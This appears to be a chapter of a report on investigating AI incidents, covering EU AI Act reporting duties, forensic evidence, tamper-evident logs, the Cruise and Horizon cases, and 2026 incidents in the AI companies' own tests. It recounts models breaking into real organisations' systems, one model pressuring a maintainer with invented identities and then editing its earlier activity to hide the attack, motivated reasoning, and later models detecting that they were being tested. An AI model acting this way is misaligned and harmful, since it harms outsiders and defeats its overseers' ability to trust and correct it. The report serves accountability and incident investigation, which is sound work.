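People can notice a death or a break-in without the year of outcome data needed to evaluate loans. After a serious incident, investigators have to find out what the system did and why, but much of the evidence may be gone within seconds.

### What must a provider do after a serious incident?

Article 73 of the AI Act sets the duties for serious incidents involving high-risk systems. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A scoring model that unlawfully marked down women would probably qualify, but one applicant's missing income probably would not.

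The provider must report to the market surveillance authority once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can't extend the time by investigating slowly, because the final deadline runs from the day it, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
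| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider that does not yet know enough can file an incomplete report and complete it later. It must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

If the vendor suspects that the reworded instruction caused the incident, it can test the old wording on a copy of the system at any time. It must tell the authority before overwriting the instruction on the bank's server, but it does not need permission. The rule binds only the provider, so the company that hosts the language model could replace the model right away without telling the authority. Article 73 also does not mention logs, which the vendor may delete after six months unless another rule or order requires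 it to keep them. The Article probably cannot be used against the vendor before December 2027.

### What can an investigator reach?

How much an investigator can find out depends largely on who holds the evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, sort investigations by access instead of by type of system. An investigator with white-box access has everything, including the model file and its training data. Grey-box access covers the deployment records, such as logs and instructions, and black-box access only inputs and outputs. Their framework follows each level through four phases:

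| Phase | White box | Grey box | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Model file, training data, all logs | Logs, instructions, retrieval sources, records of tool use | Inputs, outputs and timing |
| Preservation | Hash and sign the files | Take dated copies before the data change | Keep transcripts and the reported version name |
| Analysis | Compare the model with a known good copy; look for the training examples behind the behaviour | Match log entries; replay the parts within reach | Probe the model, or build an imitation and study that |
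| Reporting | A detailed account of the cause | A probable cause and a partial reconstruction | A description of the behaviour, with low confidence |

In one hypothetical case, a financial firm's AI assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer traces the behaviour with high confidence to corrupted training examples. The firm can show that a suspicious entry in its retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The regulator can show only that the assistant behaved harmfully, and then learns that the developer has already updated the model.

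The confidence levels in this example are invented, and nobody has yet tried the framework on a collection of real investigations. The framework also gives the regulator less access than the AI Act does. A market surveillance authority may start with only the applicant's letter, but it can demand the documentation, the logs and the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that real investigators do not fit neatly into one level of access. The bank's vendor, for example, has white-box access to its scoring model but close to black-box access to the language model.

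### Which evidence disappears first?

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the most short-lived evidence first, starting with what is in the machine's memory. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, which would look roughly like this at the bank:

| Order | Evidence | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the AI chip | The language model's intermediate numbers at 14:07 |
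| 2 | The full text the model received | The instructions and payslips, as assembled for that request |
| 3 | Data in transit | The account lookup and the reply |
| 4 | Memory of the server | The state of the program that connects the steps |
| 5 | Logs | The entries for the summary and the score |
| 6 | Retrieval sources | The account database |
| 7 | Saved records of tool use and the agent's stored memory | Any stored history of lookups |
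| 8 | Model files | The scoring model and the language model |
| 9 | Training data and development history | The vendor's old loan records |

The first four are usually gone before anyone complains, so investigators have them only if someone arranged to capture them in advance. The last two survive longest and can often be the most useful for finding the origin of a fault, but they usually stay with the developer, where the people who first notice the harm can't get them.

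The order describes how quickly each kind of evidence tends to change by itself, but company policy can reverse it. A host that retires its language model in March destroys evidence of the eighth kind, while the bank's logs from the same week may survive until September. For this reason, Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, configuration and retrieved data that produced it. Neither they nor the Act provides a way to create this link.

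### How did Anthropic find its four incidents?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic then began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day.

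In each incident, a Claude model was trying to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and it broke into a real organisation's systems. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic had held the transcripts since then and could have found the problem earlier by reading them more closely. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

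The review also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It was in a set of runs with internet access that the first search had overlooked. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, checking them first for signs of internet access and then having Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

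Anthropic had white-box access, meaning it had the models, the training data, and transcripts that held every action, every reply from the outside systems, and the models' written reasoning. It used these to establish in great detail what the models did. In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. The model published a harmful software package in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model then entered one company's database.

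### What could the transcripts show about the models' beliefs?

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. Its main reason was that the models appeared to believe the real targets were part of the exercise. The evidence was that they repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning.

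In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". By then the company had begun to experiment with the transcripts.

In one experiment, investigators showed each reply that Mythos 5 had received from an outside system to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the replies were probably from a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning only three times, in about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise a real system but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

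In another experiment, investigators replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had acted mainly because it thought nothing was real, the second share should have fallen. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

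Replays also showed that one reassuring run was not typical. In that run, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, which Anthropic took in July as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. When Anthropic later reran the same situation, the model continued the attack in most cases. The original transcript was accurate, but a single run could not show how reliably the model would stop.

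It is still unclear what Mythos 5 believed. Its answers to follow-up questions changed with the wording, and it acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question included a promise of privacy and 13% otherwise. Tools that translate the model's internal activity into text gave only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state. Anthropic also searched the training data and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. White-box access therefore did not let Anthropic explain the cause with confidence, although Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example might suggest that it would.

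Anthropic was investigating its own product, so an independent review would be useful. It has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run and signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and employees for at least eight weeks.

### What did replay add to the UK institute's logs?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped the runs within about an hour, three days after the behaviour had begun. AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that general network monitoring detected the activity, because nobody had built monitoring for the test itself.

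AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the test and found 19 actions against real people and organisations, spread over ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs. In this case, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to measure what the models could do under realistic conditions.

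In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The edited page alone could have misled an investigator, but AISI also had the transcript, including the model's reasoning.

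AISI could therefore establish what the model had done, but in August it still could not determine when the model understood that its actions were real, or to what extent the model thought it was in a fictional scenario. The transcript contained both an attack on the maintainer and a false statement that the maintainer was simulated, but it was not enough to establish whether the statement had led to the attack.

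*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the information the model had. During long tasks, the software periodically replaces the model's earlier work with a summary to keep the text short enough for the model to read at once. The investigators produced such a summary from just before the model submitted the harmful code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would cause harm. A simulator without internet access supplied all replies from outside systems.

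| Question | Original transcript | Replays |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model attack because it took the maintainer for a simulation? | It stated this, and attacked | With 16 edits it attacked in every sample, though it usually answered that this would harm a real person |
| Would an explicit ban have stopped it? | The instructions contained none | A section headed "do not attack", on top of the 16 edits, stopped it in 22 of 25 samples |
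| Was this peculiar to one model? | Two models took unsanctioned actions | Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they acknowledged the harm when asked |

The first row is the most important result because it shows that the model's excuse is a poor explanation of the attack. An investigator who accepted the excuse might have concluded that clearer labels on the test environment would solve the problem.

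Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification in the model's arguments. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though human programmers use such files too. Every invalid justification they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive was to complete the task, but they had no access to the training process and regard their evidence for the cause as indirect.

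The investigators wanted to know what the model would do to a real person, but they had to test it in a simulation, which a model could correctly recognize. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these replays because it recognized the simulation too often. In a separate test with 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code in 60% of runs, and the later Anthropic models did so in 1% or less. The later models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement is real.

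Mythos 5 seems to have been easier to stop in Anthropic's replays, where one unambiguous sentence ended the original plan, than in AISI's, where 16 edits did not. The incidents were different, but the position of the new information may also matter. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. AISI's edits were in a summary of past work. Anyone who replays the bank's refusal with a restored instruction should therefore record where the instruction appeared in the text, because the same words might have less effect if they came earlier.

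Outsiders can check some of this work. A small group of researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the full transcripts, and a larger group could read versions with sensitive details removed. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

### Why did the Cruise recordings not settle the matter?

In both cases, the organisation that held the records published an account of its own failure. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had excellent recordings of a crash, but the authorities did not get a full account of it at first.

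On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm working for Cruise, used Cruise's video, sensor data and software records to explain why the car moved again. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to pull over instead of staying where it was.

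Cruise's staff met federal and California officials the next day. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate its response, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The staff planned to rely on the video to show what had happened. They played it, or tried to play it, over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles maintains that it saw only the part up to the first stop and received the full video ten days later. Cruise's first written reports to the federal road safety regulator also left out the dragging.

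California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 the company agreed to pay the federal regulator $1.5 million. It also admitted in a settlement with prosecutors to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

Engineers reconstructed the crash in detail from the car's data, but Quinn Emanuel had to reconstruct the meetings from interviews and messages. What the California officials saw on the screen remains in dispute. Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intent to deceive them.

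An authority can reduce this risk by immediately asking for the original recording and a list of the other existing records. If the bank's vendor reported only that "the system returned a score below the cut-off", the report would be true, but the authority would not learn that the summary had left out an income.

### Does the research exemption cover the AI companies' tests?

The European Commission also depended on the companies' own accounts of the 2026 incidents. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained about the OpenAI case that "We learned of it from a corporate blog", The Next Web reported. Article 73 did not apply, because it covers high-risk systems and these were general-purpose models under test. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks their models pose, and to report serious incidents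 to the AI Office without undue delay.

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) adds that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

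On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission's response that, as of 6 December, it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations.

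The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The incidents happened during tests, and lawyers have argued that the Commission therefore has no power over them. The same paragraph keeps testing "in real world conditions" under the Act, but this probably does not help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and a model that reaches the internet by mistake is not part of such a trial.

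Bloomberg's sources suggested another route, treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is more promising if the Commission uses the incidents as evidence about models that the companies sell. A company that learns in April that its model attacks outsiders, or could have learned it by reading its transcripts, must consider that when assessing the risks of the version it releases. The exemption covers the test, but it is hard to see why it should also excuse a poor assessment of the released model. No court has ruled on the question.

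The companies also have to answer the requests honestly. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving misleading answers "is finable on its own".

Because the exemption ends when a model goes on the market, the Commission would have to establish which version ran in each test and whether Anthropic had released it by then. Anthropic describes the tests as ones it regularly runs before release. One of the four models was an internal research model, and another was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The Commission would also have to decide whether that early version counts as the same model Anthropic later sold.

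## Can the records be trusted, and what do they cost?

The European Commission has to work largely from records that OpenAI and Anthropic made and kept themselves. An authority examining the bank's refusals would be in much the same position. A vendor that fears a fine has a reason to change its log, and anyone with the right password can edit an ordinary log.

### How does a log reveal tampering?

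In a tamper-evident log, later changes leave a trace that an auditor can find. In their January 2026 proposal for audit trails, Ojewale and colleagues achieve this by storing in each entry the hash of the entry before it. A log of this kind for the refusal might look as follows, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Event | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
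| 1 | 14:06, the account lookup returns a balance of €1,200 | none | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 14:07, the scoring model returns 540 | 3fa1 | b72c |
| 3 | 14:07, the software sends the refusal letter | b72c | 09de |

The software computes each entry's hash from the event and the previous entry's hash. To check the log, an auditor recomputes the hashes from the first entry and compares them with the recorded ones.

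Suppose someone at the vendor changes the score in entry 2 to 610 to make the refusal look like the bank's mistake. The auditor's calculation for that entry now gives, say, 51e8 instead of b72c. If the forger has also written 51e8 into entry 2, that value doesn't match entry 3, which still contains b72c. Deleting entry 2, inserting a new entry before entry 3 or swapping two entries also breaks the chain.

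Deleting entry 3, the last in the log, does not break the chain, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid one. Ojewale and colleagues write that the check confirms nobody has altered or truncated the log. That is true for the end of the log only if the auditor knows from another source how many entries there should be or what the last hash was.

The chain also cannot reveal events that the software never logged or entries that were false when written. If the bank's program marks every refusal as "reviewed by a loan officer" by default, the chain will protect the false entries as well as the true ones. Janssen argues that even a complete and accurate log may lack the facts on which a legal finding depends.

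A company that holds the only copy can also rewrite the whole log. It could change entry 2, for example, recompute every hash after it and present a chain that passes the check. The demonstration software that Ojewale and colleagues published does not prevent this. It starts every log from the same fixed value and uses no secret key, so anyone who can write to the file can rebuild the log.

Their fuller design detects rewriting by giving hashes to another party. Suppose the vendor sends the bank the hash of its latest entry every midnight. If the vendor later changes an entry from Tuesday, the rebuilt chain will no longer produce the hash the bank received that night. The same check would reveal entries missing from the end of Tuesday's log. The vendor could still rewrite anything logged since the last midnight, but sending hashes more often shortens that period. An outside time-stamping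 service can receive the hashes instead of the bank, which also guards against the bank and the vendor agreeing on a false version.

Digital signatures stop the vendor from forging the bank's entries in a shared log, but a vendor that holds the only log and the only signing key can alter the log and sign the new version. The system being logged should not be able to edit the log either, given that Claude Mythos 5 disguised its own earlier activity in the UK institute's test.

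Ojewale and colleagues also want approvals and waivers recorded in the same log. Sector rules could then require an approval entry before any entry that puts a model into use, and a program could check the order. Their software shows that engineers can add such logging to common tools with little code. They leave to later research whether auditors reach better conclusions with these logs.

### What do practitioners report about their own records?

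Hashes cannot control what people choose to enter. The best evidence here on how organisations keep records in practice is a survey by Chappidi and colleagues. They recruited 400 professionals with software development experience through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They then invited those who reported working with or managing algorithmic systems to take the full survey, until they had 100 responses from 21 countries.

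| What respondents reported | Out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Their organisation automatically records information about its system | 87 |
| It also keeps some records by hand | 47 |
| It has found problems in its records | 16 |
| Outsiders have queried or challenged its records | 11 |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58 |
| Employees changed their behaviour | 22 |
| Employees tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23 |

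Problems in the records included missing details, irrelevant material and inconsistencies that nobody could resolve. Probably more than sixteen organisations have such problems, since those that never check their records will not find any.

The sample is a weak basis for general percentages. The respondents were paid volunteers, most had no more than five years' experience, and each described an organisation only from their own position in it. Their systems included tools for purchasing and logistics, many of which would not count as high-risk under the AI Act. The figure of 23 counts respondents who had noticed resistance, so it does not measure what share of employees resist. The survey still shows that evasion happens in a range of workplaces, and some of the free-text answers are more informative than the totals. One respondent described colleagues "performing mass changes to information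 so that it fits their KPI requirements" (their performance targets) and changing it back after the audit.

A tamper-evident log would help in that case because it would keep both sets of changes and the time of each, but it would not help when employees delay an entry, choose the most flattering category or leave something out.

Chappidi and colleagues call the wider process "accountability capture". They build on Philip Agre, who in 1993 used "capture" to mean reorganising work so that computers can track it. To keep records for a regulator or an internal auditor, an organisation has to break an activity into recordable units, get people to work in those units and install the means of recording them. People then adjust to the recording. For example, when some employers logged entry badges to check that people came to the office, some employees badged in, had a coffee and went home. Amazon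 then redefined a visit as at least two hours, which requires recording when people leave as well.

The bank could go through the same cycle. It makes loan officers review refusals near the cut-off and logs the time between opening a case and confirming it. Officers who learn that four seconds looks bad may open the case, answer email and confirm it after four minutes. The log would then show a plausible review time even though no review took place. The bank could catch some of this by secretly adding a few applications that are obviously missing an income figure and counting how many the officers notice.

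Of the 58 respondents who saw changes in their organisation, 50 judged them positive. They mentioned better compliance and efficiency, and one said that employees had become more careful when recording customers' details. Records are often kept to make people work more carefully. The responses are opinions, some probably from people responsible for the record-keeping, but they are a reason not to treat capture as simply a harm.

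The effect is likely to be worse when organisations use the same records to judge employees. In the survey, 47% said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one respondent wrote of an "Orwellian feeling". A loan officer who explains honestly why she overrode the score gives the vendor useful data, but she has less reason to be honest if her manager counts overrides against her. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations limit how they use such records to monitor workers.

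### What happened when courts presumed the computer was right?

Trusting records too readily can harm people, as it did in British courts. Horizon, the accounting system in Post Office branches, reported shortfalls when no money was missing. The Post Office then prosecuted subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from a faulty computer.

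Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales could not use a computer record without showing that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this rule, and Parliament did so. Under the common-law presumption that replaced the rule, courts presume that a computer was operating correctly "unless there is evidence to the contrary" (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

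A subpostmaster could therefore try to prove that Horizon was at fault, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the error reports and technical logs. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. A hash chain would not have prevented the injustice, because it would have preserved each false shortfall exactly as Horizon first recorded it.

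In a statement quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing, the ministry attributed the convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, not to the presumption. Without the presumption, a dishonest prosecutor could still have produced a witness to swear that the system worked. But the presumption meant that prosecutors didn't have to show that the system was reliable, and so didn't have to ask anyone about its faults.

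The government's call for evidence on the presumption ran from January to April 2025. Peers were still asking about its outcome when the House of Lords debated the subject on 10 March 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces an amendment that would have abolished the presumption. Courts would still have accepted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Otherwise, they would have had to be reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable.

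Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister, who preferred to act through the rules of criminal procedure. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers, according to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026). The drafts are narrower than the amendment. They concern computer evidence that combines hearsay with direct evidence and encourage compliance with existing conditions. The committee also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked.

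The next set of rules, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), was made on 29 June and did not change the part on hearsay. The presumption was therefore still in place that summer, more than a year after the call for evidence closed.

Other countries' experience suggests that the committee's fear is exaggerated. According to a letter from the minister, which Lord Arbuthnot summarised in the Lords debate, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication. He pointed out that their criminal courts still function. This short summary is weak evidence about three legal systems, but the withdrawn amendment would have avoided most of the burden anyway, because it would have required proof only where someone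 had reasonable grounds for a challenge.

That would be a sensible approach to AI logs too. The bank should have to prove that the score was 540 only if the applicant disputes it. It should then have to produce the configuration hash, the list of known faults and some evidence that the log is complete. Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how people can contest a computer error without proper access to the system it came from (Parallel Parliament). The applicant would face that difficulty if a court presumed that the bank's log was correct.

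Lord Beamish raised the example of Capture, a floppy-disk system the Post Office used before Horizon. When he first asked about it, the Post Office had no information on it, so campaigners and former users had to work out how it functioned. In March 2026, the first Capture case was on its way to the Court of Appeal. The woman in the case had died, and her elderly husband was still waiting for the result.

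### How long may anyone keep the logs?

Capture is a good argument for keeping records for decades, but the storage-limitation rule in the EU's GDPR lets an organisation keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The rule sets no fixed period, so the bank has to decide how long it needs a payslip and be able to justify that decision.

Rules on retaining records are easy to misunderstand. One respondent told Chappidi and colleagues that "a lot of GDPR and other regulations require endless retention" of business records, which is nearly the opposite of what the GDPR requires. Chappidi and colleagues also expect organisations to collect too much at first, because they do not yet know which records they will need.

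Because the AI Act's retention period for logs is short, one proposal is to keep them for ten years, like the technical documentation. If a bank did this, the evidence would still exist when a loan applicant complained in the third year. But the bank would also hold ten years of tax returns from people it had refused, many of whom never became customers, and a breach in the tenth year could expose all of them.

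Deleting data can harm the people it is meant to protect. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British case about police face recognition, in which the system deleted the images of people it did not recognise. This protected their privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system treated different groups fairly.

It would be better to keep different parts of the record for different periods. The model files, instructions and configuration hashes usually contain no personal data about applicants, so the vendor can keep them for ten years without much difficulty. The bank could keep scores and decisions until it knows how the loans turned out. It could delete the payslips once the deadline for complaints has passed, unless it has received one.

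Removing a payslip from a log entry changes the entry's hash and breaks the chain, so the software can store the payslip separately and put only its hash in the log. The bank can then delete the payslip and leave the chain intact. If the applicant complains years later and still has the same file, the bank can hash her copy, confirm that it matches and rerun the case. A new scan of the same payslip would not match. The method also works badly for short pieces of data. A computer can hash every monthly income from zero to €10,000 almost instantly, so anyone with a bare hash of an income in that range can work out the income. Even a hash that is hard to reverse may count as personal data.

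A court elsewhere can extend whatever retention period the bank chooses. The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York, and they wanted users' chats as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of a user deleting them. OpenAI objected, but the district judge upheld the order in June.

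The order covered consumer chats and many requests that businesses sent through OpenAI's API, but not requests from customers who had an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. If the bank's vendor had used an OpenAI model without such an agreement, OpenAI might have kept copies of applicants' payslips that the vendor had promised to delete.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the judge approved in October. The company still had to keep the data it had already saved and continue preserving data from accounts that the publishers identified. The court separately ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026. A log that a company keeps for safety or debugging can therefore become evidence in a dispute that its users know nothing about. Only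 data that the company never stored or had already deleted are certain to be beyond the reach of such an order.

### What would it cost to store everything?

The price of storage depends mainly on whether the vendor keeps the language model's sampling distributions, which an exact replay needs. Suppose the system makes a million decisions a year. Each takes 50 steps, and the log entry for a step takes up 20 kilobytes, or about seven pages of plain text. The total is

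1,000,000 × 50 × 20 kilobytes = 1 terabyte

which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

Now suppose the language model writes 5,000 tokens per decision. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes for each probability, the full distribution for one token takes up 200 kilobytes. The total becomes

1,000,000 × 5,000 × 200 kilobytes = 1 petabyte

or a thousand times as much. If cloud storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, the bills look like this:

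| What the vendor keeps | Per decision | Per million decisions | Cost of storing it for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steps | 1 megabyte | 1 terabyte | $240 |
| Full sampling distributions | 1 gigabyte | 1 petabyte | $240,000 |
| Only the 20 likeliest tokens at each point | 0.8 megabytes | 0.8 terabytes | About $190 |

The last row assumes that each token and its probability together take eight bytes. An investigator could not reconstruct the rare choices outside the top 20, but this would hardly matter for most questions about a refusal. Instead of storing the distributions, the vendor could recompute them from the model file and the inputs, but this requires slower model software that gives repeatable results.

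All of these figures grow with the retention period. If the vendor keeps distributions for six months, it holds about half a petabyte at any time and pays $120,000 a year. If it keeps them for ten years, it ends up with 10 petabytes and pays $2.4 million a year, or $2.40 for each new decision. Keeping the steps for ten years would cost only $2,400 a year. Scanned documents would add 2.5 terabytes per million decisions, assuming five scans of 500 kilobytes per applicant. That is more than the steps take up, but still cheap to store.

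The vendor therefore cannot plausibly cite the cost of disks as a reason not to log its steps. Staff time and security probably cost more. Every stored payslip is another copy to protect, and logging software can have faults of its own. Chappidi and colleagues mention Log4j, a widely used logging tool with a flaw that put many systems at risk in 2021. Logging also takes time while a system is running, which matters more for a self-driving car than for a loan decision.

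### Who would read the logs?

Storing a terabyte of records costs $240 a year, but paying people to read them costs far more. A bank that logs a million decisions a year, with 50 steps each, produces 50 million entries. If an official spent ten seconds on each entry, reading them all would take about 139,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 87 people.

An authority would read a sample instead. At 15 minutes per case, one official could examine 400 randomly chosen decisions in 100 hours and estimate the share of faulty ones to within about five percentage points. This would reveal a common fault, such as a summary that regularly omits second incomes. But if only one decision in a thousand were faulty, the sample would have a two-in-three chance of containing none. To find rare faults, the official would do better to start from complaints or use a program to pick out refusals sent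 without a review.

Article 70 of the AI Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate money, equipment and staff, including permanently available people with an in-depth understanding of AI, but it does not set a number. The bank's financial supervisor has experience examining banks, but its officials may never have seen a language model's trajectory.

Even a company with plenty of experts may not read its logs, as Anthropic's delay in finding its April incident showed. An authority could have a model search for suspicious cases, as Anthropic eventually did. It would then need people to check the results, because models often misidentify the step that caused a run to fail. The search would also miss cases in any batch the model was not given.

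The vendor could do much of the work instead. The design by Ojewale and colleagues includes tools that let an auditor filter the log by model or date, compare two releases and export a limited set of entries with the hashes needed to check them. With such tools, a supervisor could ask for every refusal within 20 points of the cut-off in the week after a change of instructions, and receive a few hundred cases instead of a terabyte of logs. But the tools depend on a shared format. If two vendors can follow the European logging standard and still keep different logs, the supervisor may have to learn a new format for each product.
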